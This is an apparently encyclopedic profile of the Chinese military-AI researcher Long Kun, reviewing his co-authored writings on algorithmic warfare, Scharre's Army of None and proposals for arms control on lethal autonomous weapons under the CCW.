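# Long Kun: career and writings of a Chinese researcher on military AI

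## Training, posts and publication record

Long Kun (龙坤) is a Chinese researcher who writes about artificial intelligence in war, especially autonomous weapons and attempts to control them by treaty. Long studied at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university in Changsha, and began publishing while still a student there. Long's known works date from 2017 to 2021. Nearly all are co-written, most of them with Zhu Qichao or Xu Nengwu, who have also published on autonomous weapons. Almost everything on record about Long's training and posts comes from two short author notes, from 2019 and 2020.

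Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that can select and attack people without human intervention, but governments dispute the exact definition. In *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war"), a 2019 essay on a book by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, Zhu and Long report that Scharre counts the lack of a definition among three causes of the slow progress towards arms control. States have held their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty of 1981 that restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, date the start of these talks to 2014. An open-ended group of governmental experts has led them since 2017, so Long's papers on the subject, from 2019 and 2020, belong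 to that group's early years. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a growing number of participants are dissatisfied with the process, and many argue that other forums would move faster towards an international instrument.

### NUDT and its strategy think tank

NUDT trains officers and technical specialists for the Chinese armed forces. It is probably best known outside China for its Tianhe supercomputers, but it also has scholars who work on security policy, including Long. The university runs a think tank on defence science and technology strategy, the 国防科技战略研究智库. As its name indicates, the think tank studies how new military technologies may affect warfare and relations between states, rather than how to build them.

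The think tank takes people from more than one part of the university. In the 2019 essay, Zhu appears both as a researcher there and as director of an institute for national security and military strategy in NUDT's college of advanced interdisciplinary studies. Long came from the college of arts and sciences (文理学院). For both, the think tank was secondary to a main affiliation.

### The two author notes

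Chinese journals usually print a line or two on each author's post and affiliation. The fullest evidence for Long is the note in the second 2020 issue of 国际展望 (*Global Review*), a journal of international affairs. It describes Long as a doctoral student in NUDT's college of arts and sciences and a 实习研究员, or trainee researcher, at the think tank.

An earlier author note accompanies Zhu and Long's essay in the second 2019 volume of 中国国际战略评论 (*China International Strategy Review*). It lists the same college, think tank and title for Long, who was then a master's student and had become a doctoral student by the later note.

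The step can be dated only loosely. The essay's footnotes list website visits from March to early September 2019 and cite an article from another journal's fifth issue of that year, so the authors were still working on the text around September, when the Chinese academic year begins. Long may have started the doctorate that autumn while the essay was in press with an older description attached, though neither note confirms this. Neither the first degree nor the subject of the master's degree is on record. A Chinese master's course normally takes two or three years, which would put Long's first known paper, from 2017, near the beginning of the course or shortly before it.

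The title 实习研究员 has two possible meanings. 实习 is the everyday word for an internship or practical training, and 研究员 means researcher. In the Chinese system of research posts, the compound is also the name of the lowest of four grades, below assistant, associate and full researcher. Zhu's title in the 2019 note, 研究员 alone, is the highest grade. It is unclear from the notes whether the think tank had formally appointed Long to the lowest grade or was using the word for a student placement. The translation "trainee researcher" covers both cases, while "research fellow" would suggest completed training and a settled position, and there is no evidence for either.

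No source identifies Zhu or Xu as Long's supervisor. Both wrote with Long during these years, and research students in China often publish with their supervisors, but joint publication is not enough to establish which of the two, if either, had that role.

### The military project behind the 2020 paper

According to its acknowledgement, the paper in *Global Review* came out of a 2018 project of the Chinese military's Office for International Military Cooperation. This office manages the armed forces' relations with foreign militaries, so a paper on how states might control autonomous weapons falls close to its work. The acknowledgement is therefore good evidence of institutional interest in the subject. At the time of the project, the expert group in Geneva had only recently begun to meet.

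The acknowledgement is much weaker evidence of official approval. An office can sponsor a project without endorsing every argument its researchers later publish, and there is no sign that this office adopted the paper's proposals. The acknowledgement also doesn't show that Long led the project. Long was still a master's student in 2019, and is more likely to have joined the project in 2018 than to have run it.

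Military funding is not unusual in this field. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, found that most of the authors worked for military institutes, universities and companies. The most cited and most downloaded article examined the military potential of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. A joint army research fund and China's national science foundation supported the work, and one of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng, was at the military's National Defence University. The study treats the articles as a view into military thinking, not as the military's official stance. The writers also disagree, so articles with a military affiliation cannot all represent policy. Most urged China to hurry, but Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI with only a vague idea of its prospects could set back military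 modernisation.

### Publications

The table lists works traced through a citation or an author credit. It is incomplete, and the last entry is probably Long Kun's.

| Date | Work | Co-authors | Publisher or journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Paper on algorithmic warfare | Zhu Qichao | |
| 2019 | 无人军队：自主武器与未来战争, Chinese translation of Paul Scharre's *Army of None* | Zhu Qichao, Wang Shu (王姝) | World Affairs Press (世界知识出版社), Beijing |
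| 2019, no. 5 | 联合国CCW框架下致命性自主武器系统军控辩争的焦点与趋势 ("Focal points and trends in the arms control debate on LAWS under the UN CCW") | Xu Nengwu | 国际安全研究 (*Journal of International Security Studies*) |
| 2019, second volume | Review essay on *Army of None*, pp. 238–252 | Zhu Qichao | 中国国际战略评论 (*China International Strategy Review*) |
| 2020, no. 2 | Paper on arms control for LAWS | Xu Nengwu | 国际展望 (*Global Review*) |
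| 2021, no. 5 | 人工智能给军事安全带来的机遇与挑战 ("Opportunities and challenges brought by artificial intelligence to military security"), pp. 18–26; author given as "Long, K." | "Li, W." | 信息安全与通信保密 (*Information Security and Communications Privacy*) |

Long Kun is not a rare name, and a list like this could easily merge two people, but the risk is small for 2019 and 2020. A footnote in the review essay cites the article by Xu and Long on the CCW debate as the present writer's own work. Zhu had no part in that article, so the writer must be Long. Another footnote credits the translation of *Army of None* to Zhu, Wang and Long. The person who wrote with Zhu is therefore the person who wrote with Xu, and the 2020 author note gives the same college, think tank and title as the 2019 note. No such footnote supports the attribution of the 2017 paper, but its co-author and subject both fit.

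The evidence that Long co-wrote the 2021 paper is weaker. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* cites the paper for the view that AI could bring a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons, but lists the authors only as "Li, W. and Long, K." Several Chinese given names begin with K, and none of Long's known co-authors is called Li. The attribution is still likely because the subject and date fit. An author note with a full name and an NUDT affiliation would settle it.

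The footnote about the translation also shows that two of the book's three translators wrote the review essay. They were introducing Chinese readers to a book they had translated, so the essay is not an outsider's assessment, though it ends with objections to some of Scharre's views.

Long is listed last in the translation credit, the review essay and the 2019 article with Xu. Chinese institutions tend to give the first author most of the credit when they judge a researcher's output, but the order of names doesn't show who drafted which pages. Xu was working on LAWS and arms control before collaborating with Long. The review essay's opening footnote lists a 2018 article on the subject that Xu wrote with Ge Hongchang.

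Long's first paper appeared in 2017, when many other Chinese writers also began publishing on military AI. The study of 140 articles found minimal interest in the subject among Chinese defence writers until 2015, and then a rapid rise. It links the rise to AlphaGo's victories over leading human players and to the American "Third Offset" strategy of late 2014, which Chinese strategists read as a plan to use AI to keep ahead of China and Russia. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan whose aims included support for military command and decision-making.

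That study doesn't show how much Long has published, however, because its sample includes only articles from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest academic database, with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in the title. The 2021 paper meets the title requirement, but the 2019 article with Xu and the review essay with Zhu do not, because their titles refer to autonomous weapons, arms control and future war. A fuller list would require searching by author and using affiliations to rule out other people with the same name.

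### After 2020

There is no record of a doctoral thesis by Long, or of any post Long held after 2020. It is not known whether Long finished the doctorate, stayed at NUDT or left research.

A later post would most likely appear in the author note of a new article, as the earlier ones did. It may also appear on the website of an institution abroad, since some publish short biographies of Chinese scholars who take part in their work. SIPRI's *Liu Yangyue*, for example, is a single sentence that identifies Liu as an associate professor in NUDT's College of Humanities and Social Sciences. A similar sentence about Long would answer most of the open questions. English searches can mislead, however, because the college in Long's notes, 文理学院, translates as "arts and sciences", and it is not clear whether this is the same college as Liu's.

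A thesis would normally appear in a Chinese dissertation database or a library catalogue, but military universities can keep theses on sensitive subjects out of public collections, so an empty search is weak evidence that Long did not complete the degree. The absence of a staff page or publications would also be weak evidence about Long's employment, because many jobs open to an NUDT graduate in this field, especially in the armed forces, involve no public staff page or expectation of publishing.

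## Writings on AI and warfare with Zhu Qichao and others

Zhu Qichao (朱启超) is Long's most frequent co-author, and Zhu's career is much easier to follow than Long's. According to the author note to 军用人工智能国际安全治理亟待加强 ("International security governance of military AI urgently needs strengthening"), a commentary that Zhu and Wang Wenjia (王文佳) published in the newspaper 环球时报 (*Global Times*), Zhu was deputy director of the NUDT strategy think tank in February 2023. Long had been a trainee researcher there.

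Zhu has since written about national security more broadly. In *AI Empowerment of National Security*, an article from about 2025, Zhu calls two common views of AI incomplete: that it is a tool for making security work more efficient, and that it is a threat in its own right. Part of the reason is that AI also changes the balance of power between states. Zhu's case for using AI starts from the weaknesses of human decision-making. Officials receive more information than they can absorb, reports lose accuracy as they pass through a bureaucracy, and people rely too much on past experience or on what their colleagues think. Algorithms can make up for some of this, but a system that nobody can explain may hide its own biases.

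Most of Zhu's military examples are American. Zhu writes that four AI systems in the US Army's Project Convergence exercises cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. Zhu presents Deep Green, a Pentagon research project meant to help commanders compare plans, as recent, but it began in the late 2000s, and the Chinese military researcher Hu Xiaofeng was already writing about it in 2016.

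This attention to America is typical of Chinese writing on military AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* found that Chinese authors use the United States as a benchmark for China's progress and a model to copy, and that they write more about catching up with it than overtaking it. Zhu and Long's first known joint paper also took up an American idea.

### Algorithmic warfare

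算法战争的概念、特点与影响 ("The concept, features and effects of algorithmic warfare") is a seven-page paper in the sixth 2017 issue of 国防科技, a defence journal that NUDT publishes. In April 2017 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, had set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Despite its name, the team began with the narrow job of using machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch.

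"Algorithmic warfare" has since come to mean, much more broadly, warfare in which the quality of algorithms and data becomes a main source of advantage. Project Maven's first task doesn't show that such a change is coming, because software can save analysts a lot of time without changing how armies fight. Anyone making the broader claim has to explain why better software would decide battles.

The usual argument for autonomous weapons is speed, as Zhu and Long explain in their 2019 review essay on Scharre's book. They use the OODA loop, in which John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster and more accurately is more likely to win. Zhu and Long write that the US military hopes autonomous weapons will shorten the cycle to microseconds or less, which would matter most against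 an attack by many missiles at once. But the argument depends on accuracy as much as speed, since a quick decision to fire at the wrong aircraft is worse than a slow decision.

Other Chinese officers were also building concepts around algorithms. In early 2019 Li Minghai, a senior colonel at China's National Defence University, introduced the "algorithm game" (算法博弈), according to 算法博弈對共軍戰爭控制之影響 ("The influence of the algorithm game on the Chinese military's control of war", 2019), an article in a journal of Taiwan's defence ministry. Li wanted to combine it with AI so that the Chinese military could keep control of a war once it had started. This term was also borrowed, in this case from algorithmic game theory, which uses computer science to study strategic choices by competing parties. There is no evidence that Li drew on Zhu and Long's paper.

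### The translation of *Army of None*

Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, was an unusual author for a Chinese military university to translate. He served in Afghanistan with the US Army Rangers and later led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the 2012 US policy on autonomy in weapons.

The book's Chinese publisher, World Affairs Press, also publishes the Chinese edition of *China International Strategy Review*, according to the preface to the journal's first 2019 volume. Zhu and Long were therefore reviewing their own translation in a journal from the same publisher. This makes their praise less reliable, but the essay is still a good guide to what they took from Scharre.

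Zhu and Long start with Scharre's definition of autonomy, which they think clears up much confusion. He defines it as a machine's ability to carry out a task by itself, which doesn't require a soul or free will. He describes it along three dimensions.

The first is the task. Tasks differ in importance, complexity and risk, and a machine can be autonomous in one but not another. A car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision is autonomous in braking, but the driver still steers, so it makes little sense to ask whether the car as a whole is autonomous.

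The second dimension is the human's place in the decision loop. A semi-autonomous system does part of the job and then waits for a person "in the loop" to authorise the next step. A supervised system goes through the whole cycle by itself, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. A fully autonomous system completes the cycle with the person "out of the loop".

The third is the machine's sophistication. An old-fashioned thermostat, which responds to a single temperature threshold, is "automatic". A programmable digital thermostat is "automated", because it follows more complicated rules and uses several inputs. Scharre uses "autonomous" only for something like a driverless car, which needs only a destination and works out the rest. More complex systems are harder for their users to predict.

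A weapon's sophistication does not determine how much humans are involved in using it. A landmine is very simple, but nobody is in or on the loop when it explodes. A sophisticated targeting system may still have to wait for an officer's approval. A rule about advanced AI would therefore cover different weapons from a rule about human control.

Zhu and Long are less careful when they move from autonomy to weapons. They cite Scharre's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can search for a target, decide to attack it and carry out the attack, all independently. They then divide autonomous weapons into semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous. But a semi-autonomous weapon has to wait for a person to act, so it doesn't meet that definition. Their examples are clearer. They class precision-guided munitions as semi-autonomous, the Aegis air-defence system on American warships as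 supervised, and the Israeli Harpy drone as fully autonomous.

### War by machine

Besides speed, Zhu and Long list two military advantages of autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons need fewer people, whereas a single remotely piloted Predator drone needs dozens to fly it and analyse its data. They can also keep operating when an enemy jams their communications, which would make a remotely controlled weapon useless.

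The first risk is that operators trust a system too much or too little. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence unit shot down an allied Tornado aircraft after the system mistook it for a missile. Scharre thinks the crew trusted the machine too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Scharre thinks this crew trusted their automated system too little. The two cases usefully show that accidents don't come only from machines, but also that advice to trust a system "appropriately" is little help to an operator who has seconds to decide.

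Scharre also fears a "flash war". In financial markets, trading programs have reacted to one another so fast that prices collapsed before anyone could intervene, and he thinks something similar could happen between autonomous military systems, especially in cyberspace. He proposes keeping a person in the system as a kind of circuit breaker. This is hard to reconcile with the military case for speed, because a person would be too slow to interrupt a war that unfolds in microseconds.

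On whether autonomous weapons would make war between major powers more likely, Zhu and Long leave the question open, as they think Scharre does. Fully autonomous weapons don't depend on communications, so an enemy would have less reason to open a war by attacking satellites. But leaders might be unable to call the weapons back. Scharre's comparison is the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after negotiators had agreed to end the war, because the news had not reached them. (The essay puts the battle in 1812; it took place in January 1815.)

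He also considers the "mad robot theory", his term for the idea that leaders on both sides may act more cautiously in a crisis if nobody can predict what autonomous weapons will do. The theory works only if leaders distrust the machines, and the Patriot case suggests that people who rely on a system every day may trust it.

Zhu and Long think the chapters on ethics are the best in the book. Machines feel no pity, so they would never spare an enemy soldier as human soldiers sometimes do, and people may kill more readily if they don't feel responsible for it. But machines don't torture or rape, and they may be more precise. The philosopher Peter Asaro objects to autonomous weapons however many lives they might save, because letting an algorithm decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity. Scharre answers that no law or tradition has ever promised soldiers a dignified death, and that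 being killed by a machine gun or a bomb is no more dignified than being killed by an autonomous weapon.

Scharre's reply is strong against the claim that death by machine is worse for the victim, but weaker against the claim that a person ought to have made the decision, which is closer to Asaro's argument. Zhu and Long seem to partly recognize this weakness, because soon after reporting the reply they write that fully autonomous weapons could strip killing of all humanity. They don't make clear whether this is Scharre's view or their own.

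Zhu and Long test the weapons against three principles of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Attackers must distinguish military from civilian targets, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must not use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Zhu and Long conclude that the AI of 2019 could hardly satisfy all three, though they allow that later systems might. This conclusion is too broad by their own account, because they accept that proportionality is easy to respect in space or the deep sea, where there are no civilians, and that the rule on suffering concerns how a weapon injures people rather than how it chooses them. Their argument applies to crowded battlefields, where even trained soldiers struggle to tell fighters from civilians. They are more convincing when they agree with Scharre that the laws of war bind people, not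 machines, so people have to keep control of decisions about life and death.

### Objections to Scharre, and whose they are

The essay ends with two kinds of criticism, the first analytical. Scharre predicts that autonomous weapons will strengthen the major military powers at first and favour weaker states later, as the technology spreads, but Zhu and Long complain that he never explains how this would happen. They also think he doesn't sufficiently develop any of his four options for arms control: a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a code of conduct, and a general principle on the role of human judgement in war.

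The first of these complaints is fair, and Zhu later partly answered it. Zhu wrote in an article from about 2025 that AI widens the gap between strong and weak states, because leading countries can use it to press their advantage and others come to depend on them. Zhu added that a country that masters the technology can still overtake its rivals. This is more pessimistic about weak states than Scharre's forecast, although Zhu said little about the cheap, easily copied software that made Scharre think the balance would shift.

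The second kind of criticism is political. Zhu and Long accuse Scharre of American bias for calling Syria and Iraq "rogue states", for using the Japanese name for the Diaoyu Islands, and for describing China as moving towards a high-tech surveillance state. They don't mention that their footnotes place all of these passages in the Chinese edition. The translators, Long among them, therefore seem to have left in Scharre's remarks about Chinese surveillance and then objected to them in a separate essay, and readers in China could see both.

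It is hard to say how much of this was Long's own opinion. Long publicly accepted the essay's arguments by signing it, but the two authors don't say who wrote what, and Zhu was much more senior. There is no record of anything Long wrote alone to compare it with. Zhu's work without Long contains similar criticism of American policy, so those passages may owe more to Zhu. The footnote in the arms control section identifies Long as the writer, which suggests that Long drafted at least some of that section. The translation shows that Long knew the book closely, but it is even weaker evidence of Long's opinions, because translators often work on books they disagree with.

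### AI and relations between China and the United States

Zhu and Long also wrote for readers abroad. "How will artificial intelligence impact Sino–US relations?" appeared in 2019 in the English edition of *China International Strategy Review*. That year the edition changed from a book series to a regular journal with Springer Nature, according to the preface to the Chinese edition. An international publisher probably made this article easier for foreign scholars to find than anything Long had published in Chinese.

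Zhu has since criticized the United States bluntly. In their 2023 commentary, Zhu and Wang discuss a summit in The Hague on the responsible military use of AI, where more than 60 of the 80 or so countries present signed a non-binding call to action. They partly blame the United States for the lack of a stronger agreement, saying it resists a treaty on autonomous weapons and restricts trade in chips and other technology while talking of cooperation. They write that Russia also obstructs a treaty, but they don't place China in any of the camps they describe. They still want China, the United States and Russia to talk more and agree on confidence-building measures, so that the misuse of military AI doesn't escalate a conflict.

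The two governments have since taken some steps in that direction. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the countries' leaders met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace these steps in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a report from Tsinghua University, which has run unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019.

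Xiao Qian, one of the contributors, worries that a government could mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack. This fear is similar to Scharre's flash war, but adds human misjudgement to the speed of machines. Sun Chenghao is more cautious than Zhu and Wang about what the governments should discuss. Sun wants them to build on the nuclear agreement, perhaps by bringing in Britain, France and Russia, before attempting substantive military talks. Sun also thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. The 2024 agreement doesn't cover conventional autonomous weapons, the subject of most of Long's work, though Sun suggests extending its principle to other strategic systems.

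### The 2021 paper and its use abroad

Long Kun is slightly more likely to have co-written the 2021 paper on AI and military security because it appeared in 信息安全与通信保密, a journal Long evidently knew. The first footnote of Zhu and Long's 2019 essay cites an article on AI and national security from that journal. However, many others in the field would also have known it.

The paper's traceable use abroad has been slight. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* cites it once, in a footnote on a third revolution in warfare. The footnote's main source is an article in *The Atlantic* by the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, and it cites Li and Long as an example of Chinese authors who agree with him. It also cites a Brookings article by T. Stefanick on why AI has not yet transformed the military. The study does not discuss Li and Long's reasoning.

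## Proposals for controlling autonomous weapons, with Xu Nengwu

Xu Nengwu (徐能武) is a professor in the NUDT college where Long was a student. Long and Xu wrote two papers on how states might control autonomous weapons. The 2019 paper covers the main disputes in the CCW talks and where they were heading. The 2020 paper covers why the talks were making so little progress, what might help, and what China should do.

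The 2019 paper appeared as the talks were shifting from definitions to human control. Zhu Rongsheng (not Long's co-author Zhu Qichao), Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi interviewed delegates and sat in on six of the expert group's meetings. In 致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治 ("The alliance politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons", 2023), they write that the delegates had argued for a time, without progress, about what separates an autonomous machine from an automated or an intelligent one. In their view, the idea of human control helped the delegates move past this, partly because it was vague enough for each government to read its own position into it. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which raised the possibility of building human control into different stages of a weapon's life.

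### Four obstacles

Long and Xu's 2020 paper lists four obstacles to arms control: states dispute the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, the great powers are unwilling to accept limits, the weapons are militarily tempting, and nobody has worked out how to assign responsibility or verify compliance.

By August 2019, 12 states had opposed a treaty banning the weapons. They were a small minority, but any one of them could block a treaty because the CCW works by consensus. The United States preferred the term "human judgement" to "human control". In 2018 it argued that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon, and that autonomy already helps people defend themselves, for example by aiming the Phalanx gun at incoming shells.

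Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues think states' positions depend heavily on what they can build. Rich countries have invested heavily in military automation for decades. Poorer ones lack the training data, funds and equipment to catch up, so they would lose little from a ban and would gain from one that held their rivals back. Their moral objections may still be sincere. Palestine's delegates feared that rich states would test autonomous weapons in other people's countries, and the nuclear tests in the South Pacific are a precedent. But support for a ban can be shallow. One official from a developing country told the researchers that the subject was not a priority for many governments, and some sent a single delegate, or an intern, to the talks.

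The military appeal of autonomous weapons is hard to separate from the great powers' unwillingness to limit them. A government that thinks these weapons will win battles has a reason to refuse a treaty or cheat on one it has signed. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that no major military, including China's, would accept serious limits on development.

Responsibility for an autonomous attack is difficult to assign because so many people contribute to it. If a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the commander may not have known that it could make this error, and the programmers may not have anticipated where it would be used. Limits on autonomy are also harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. As Kania points out, a drone's appearance doesn't reveal how far it can operate without remote control. A software update could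 also change its degree of autonomy after an inspection.

### What Long and Xu propose

Long and Xu begin with existing law. They invoke the principles of distinction and proportionality, which also appear in the essay on Scharre's book. They add precaution, which requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is civilian. They also invoke the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and provides that where no treaty covers a case, people still have the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause is useful against a new weapon that no treaty mentions, but governments can disagree about what the public conscience demands.

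They next propose that states review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires the protocol's parties, including China, to check whether a new weapon would break international law. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako objects that China and the other major powers carry out these reviews themselves and disclose very little about them. Reviews may therefore stop a careful government from fielding an unlawful weapon, but they do little to reassure its rivals.

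Long and Xu also want a new protocol to the CCW. The convention is a framework to which states attach separate protocols, five so far, on undetectable fragments, mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The laser protocol is the most encouraging precedent, because states agreed to it before armies were using such weapons widely. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not others, such as high-energy lasers that could attack satellites. An army can give up one kind of laser without losing much, but autonomy is a capability that could go into almost any weapon.

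Perhaps for this reason, Long and Xu would limit the ban to fully autonomous weapons. They would back it with verification, although verification faces a difficulty they had listed among the obstacles.

They advise China to support the UN talks, press for a narrow definition of LAWS, and insist that people make decisions about life and death. They also say China should make sure that arms control doesn't damage civilian AI, and should keep developing military AI in case the talks fail.

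### A munition that can be recalled

Long and Xu's advice on definitions is hard to reconcile with their praise for the broad definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross. In a 2016 statement to the CCW experts' meeting, the Red Cross defined an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It acknowledged that this definition covers some weapons already in service and considered that an advantage, because experience with them helps people judge which new weapons would be unacceptable. It also noted that others preferred a definition limited to the weapons that cause most concern.

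Long and Xu recommend that China adopt a definition of the narrower kind, with the added condition that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun.

Suppose an army launches a small flying munition that circles over a battlefield, looks for vehicles matching a stored profile, chooses one and dives at it. Nobody approves the target, but an operator several kilometres away can order the munition by radio to break off at any moment before impact. The Red Cross definition counts this as an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks targets by itself, while the narrower definition does not, because someone could have stopped it. A treaty using the narrower definition would not cover it, even if the operator was watching thirty munitions at once and had two seconds to notice that one had picked an ambulance.

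If the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can recall the munition, and a weapon that was outside the definition at launch arguably falls within it during flight. Even if the treaty classified weapons by their design, as a government might propose, the recall function would fail in the conditions for which armies had bought the weapons, because jamming is one of the reasons they want autonomous weapons.

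The case for a narrow definition is partly practical, because great powers won't give up air-defence systems they already rely on, and a modest treaty that includes the major military powers may do more good than a strict one without them. A narrow definition also fits Long and Xu's advice that China keep developing military AI, since a treaty covering fewer weapons would restrict less of that work.

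Weapons that nobody can stop are already hard to reconcile with the law, because an attacker who can't call off a strike will struggle to meet the duty of precaution, which Long and Xu invoke. Kania adds that no military seems to want a weapon its own operators can't switch off. A ban would therefore forbid weapons that armies have little wish to build.

The narrow ban would also do little to uphold the principle that people should decide about life and death. The recallable munition makes that decision itself unless a person overrules it in time. Long and Xu could keep both the principle and the narrow ban if a second set of rules governed all weapons outside the ban and required more than a working radio link for recalling them.

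### Banning a weapon but not the research

Long and Xu would ban the development of fully autonomous weapons, but they warn against hasty bans on related research. This warning fits their advice to protect civilian AI. Munitions and driverless cars use closely related software to recognise objects such as trucks, so a ban on the underlying research would affect both.

The two positions are compatible if a treaty's restrictions apply only late in development. Research on image recognition and navigation would stay legal, but states could not combine them in a weapon that finds and kills targets without human supervision. Chemical weapons treaties work in roughly this way, since they restrict which chemicals states make and for what purposes, without banning chemistry itself.

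The comparison is weaker for military research. A supervised weapon and a fully autonomous one may share the same airframe, sensors and targeting software, and differ only in whether the program waits for human approval. Kania expected that China could modify some of its advanced drones to operate with more autonomy instead of under remote control. A country that followed Long and Xu's advice to keep developing military AI could therefore comply with the ban but need only a small change to break it. Its rivals would see this and have reason to do the same, and these precautions against the talks failing would together make failure more likely.

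### China's official positions

China's official definition is narrower than the one in Long and Xu's paper. In April 2018 its delegation told the CCW expert group that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It described these weapons by five features, which Kania quotes: they are lethal; no human intervenes or has control at any point in their task; nobody can terminate them once they have started; they kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and they learn from their environment, so that their abilities grow beyond what people expected.

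A 2022 Chinese working paper kept all five features and used them to divide autonomous weapons into two groups. Under the proposal, states would prohibit "unacceptable" systems, which have the five features, and regulate "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control and comply with humanitarian law. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reproduces the paper's main points. In the glossary's Chinese edition, people must also be able to stop an acceptable system at any time. China said it went no further because general prohibitions could damage countries' legitimate defence and their right to use the technology peacefully. It also argued that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern if it stays out of the "killing chain", as in a reconnaissance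 drone.

The five features are cumulative, so a weapon with only four of them is not "unacceptable". Even a landmine would escape. It is lethal, it works with nobody present, its owner usually can't switch it off, and it will kill a child as readily as a soldier, but it never learns anything. (Mines have their own CCW protocol, so this is a test of the definition rather than a real loophole.)

The working paper's two classes also leave out some weapons. If the munition in the earlier example had no radio link, it would not count as acceptable, because nobody could stop it, but it would not count as unacceptable either, because it attacks only certain vehicles and doesn't learn. Such a munition is much closer to what armies might buy than a weapon with all five features.

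Mako similarly criticises the cumulative test for excluding many of the systems that China is developing, including some that might fail to tell civilians from fighters. For systems below the threshold, China asks only for "appropriate" human involvement, which Mako thinks in practice means a person supervising the weapon rather than approving each target. Researchers at Tsinghua's CISS have a stricter idea of control. They note that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term, but take it to mean that people confirm the attack at critical points, including just before the strike. The recallable munition would not meet that requirement, but could still be acceptable under the working paper.

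Since 2022 China's position has changed more in emphasis than in content. In October 2025 it told a UN General Assembly committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on how to define the weapons and what the rules should cover. The following month it abstained when 156 states backed a resolution calling for faster work on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it.

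On 27 November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control. Jiang Tianjiao, who teaches at Fudan University, writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025) that it was the first to give a chapter to the governance of new fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang expects China to be more active on these subjects as a result. According to Jiang, the document reflects Beijing's view that the danger comes more from the unilateral conduct of particular countries than from the technologies themselves.

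The defence ministry took the same position in a statement on 11 March 2026. A reporter had asked about the US military's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and its use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and said that humans must remain in charge of military AI. The English version adds a clause, absent from the Chinese, that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. The addition may be only a translator's elaboration, since China had made the same point in the CCW for years, but the difference between the versions is a reason not to treat the clause as a new commitment.

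Long and Xu's advice closely resembles these positions in places, above all in the condition that nobody can stop the weapon. China had already adopted that condition in 2018, two years before their paper, so they more likely took it from their government than the other way round. The 2022 working paper could have come straight from the 2018 statement without their input, so the resemblance is not evidence that they influenced policy. On one point they went further than the government had in 2018, when China proposed to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons and not their development.

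### The talks after the 2026 review conference

The CCW's members held their seventh review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Expectations had risen in September, when Arab News reported agreement on a text (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 parties.

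The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with less than those governments wanted. Delegates could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which the United States and others opposed, but they did agree to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of LAWS. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the proceedings, welcomed this as a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Ziegler (2026) reports both reactions in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They can be reconciled, since states now have a mandate to draft an instrument after years of discussion but have not agreed that it will be binding.

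This is close to what Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues predicted in January 2023. They thought a new protocol was possible but would probably fall short of strict requirements for human control. The work stays in the UN forum that Long and Xu wanted China to support, but the Swiss description of the mandate mentions only the use of the weapons, and Long and Xu also wanted to ban their development.

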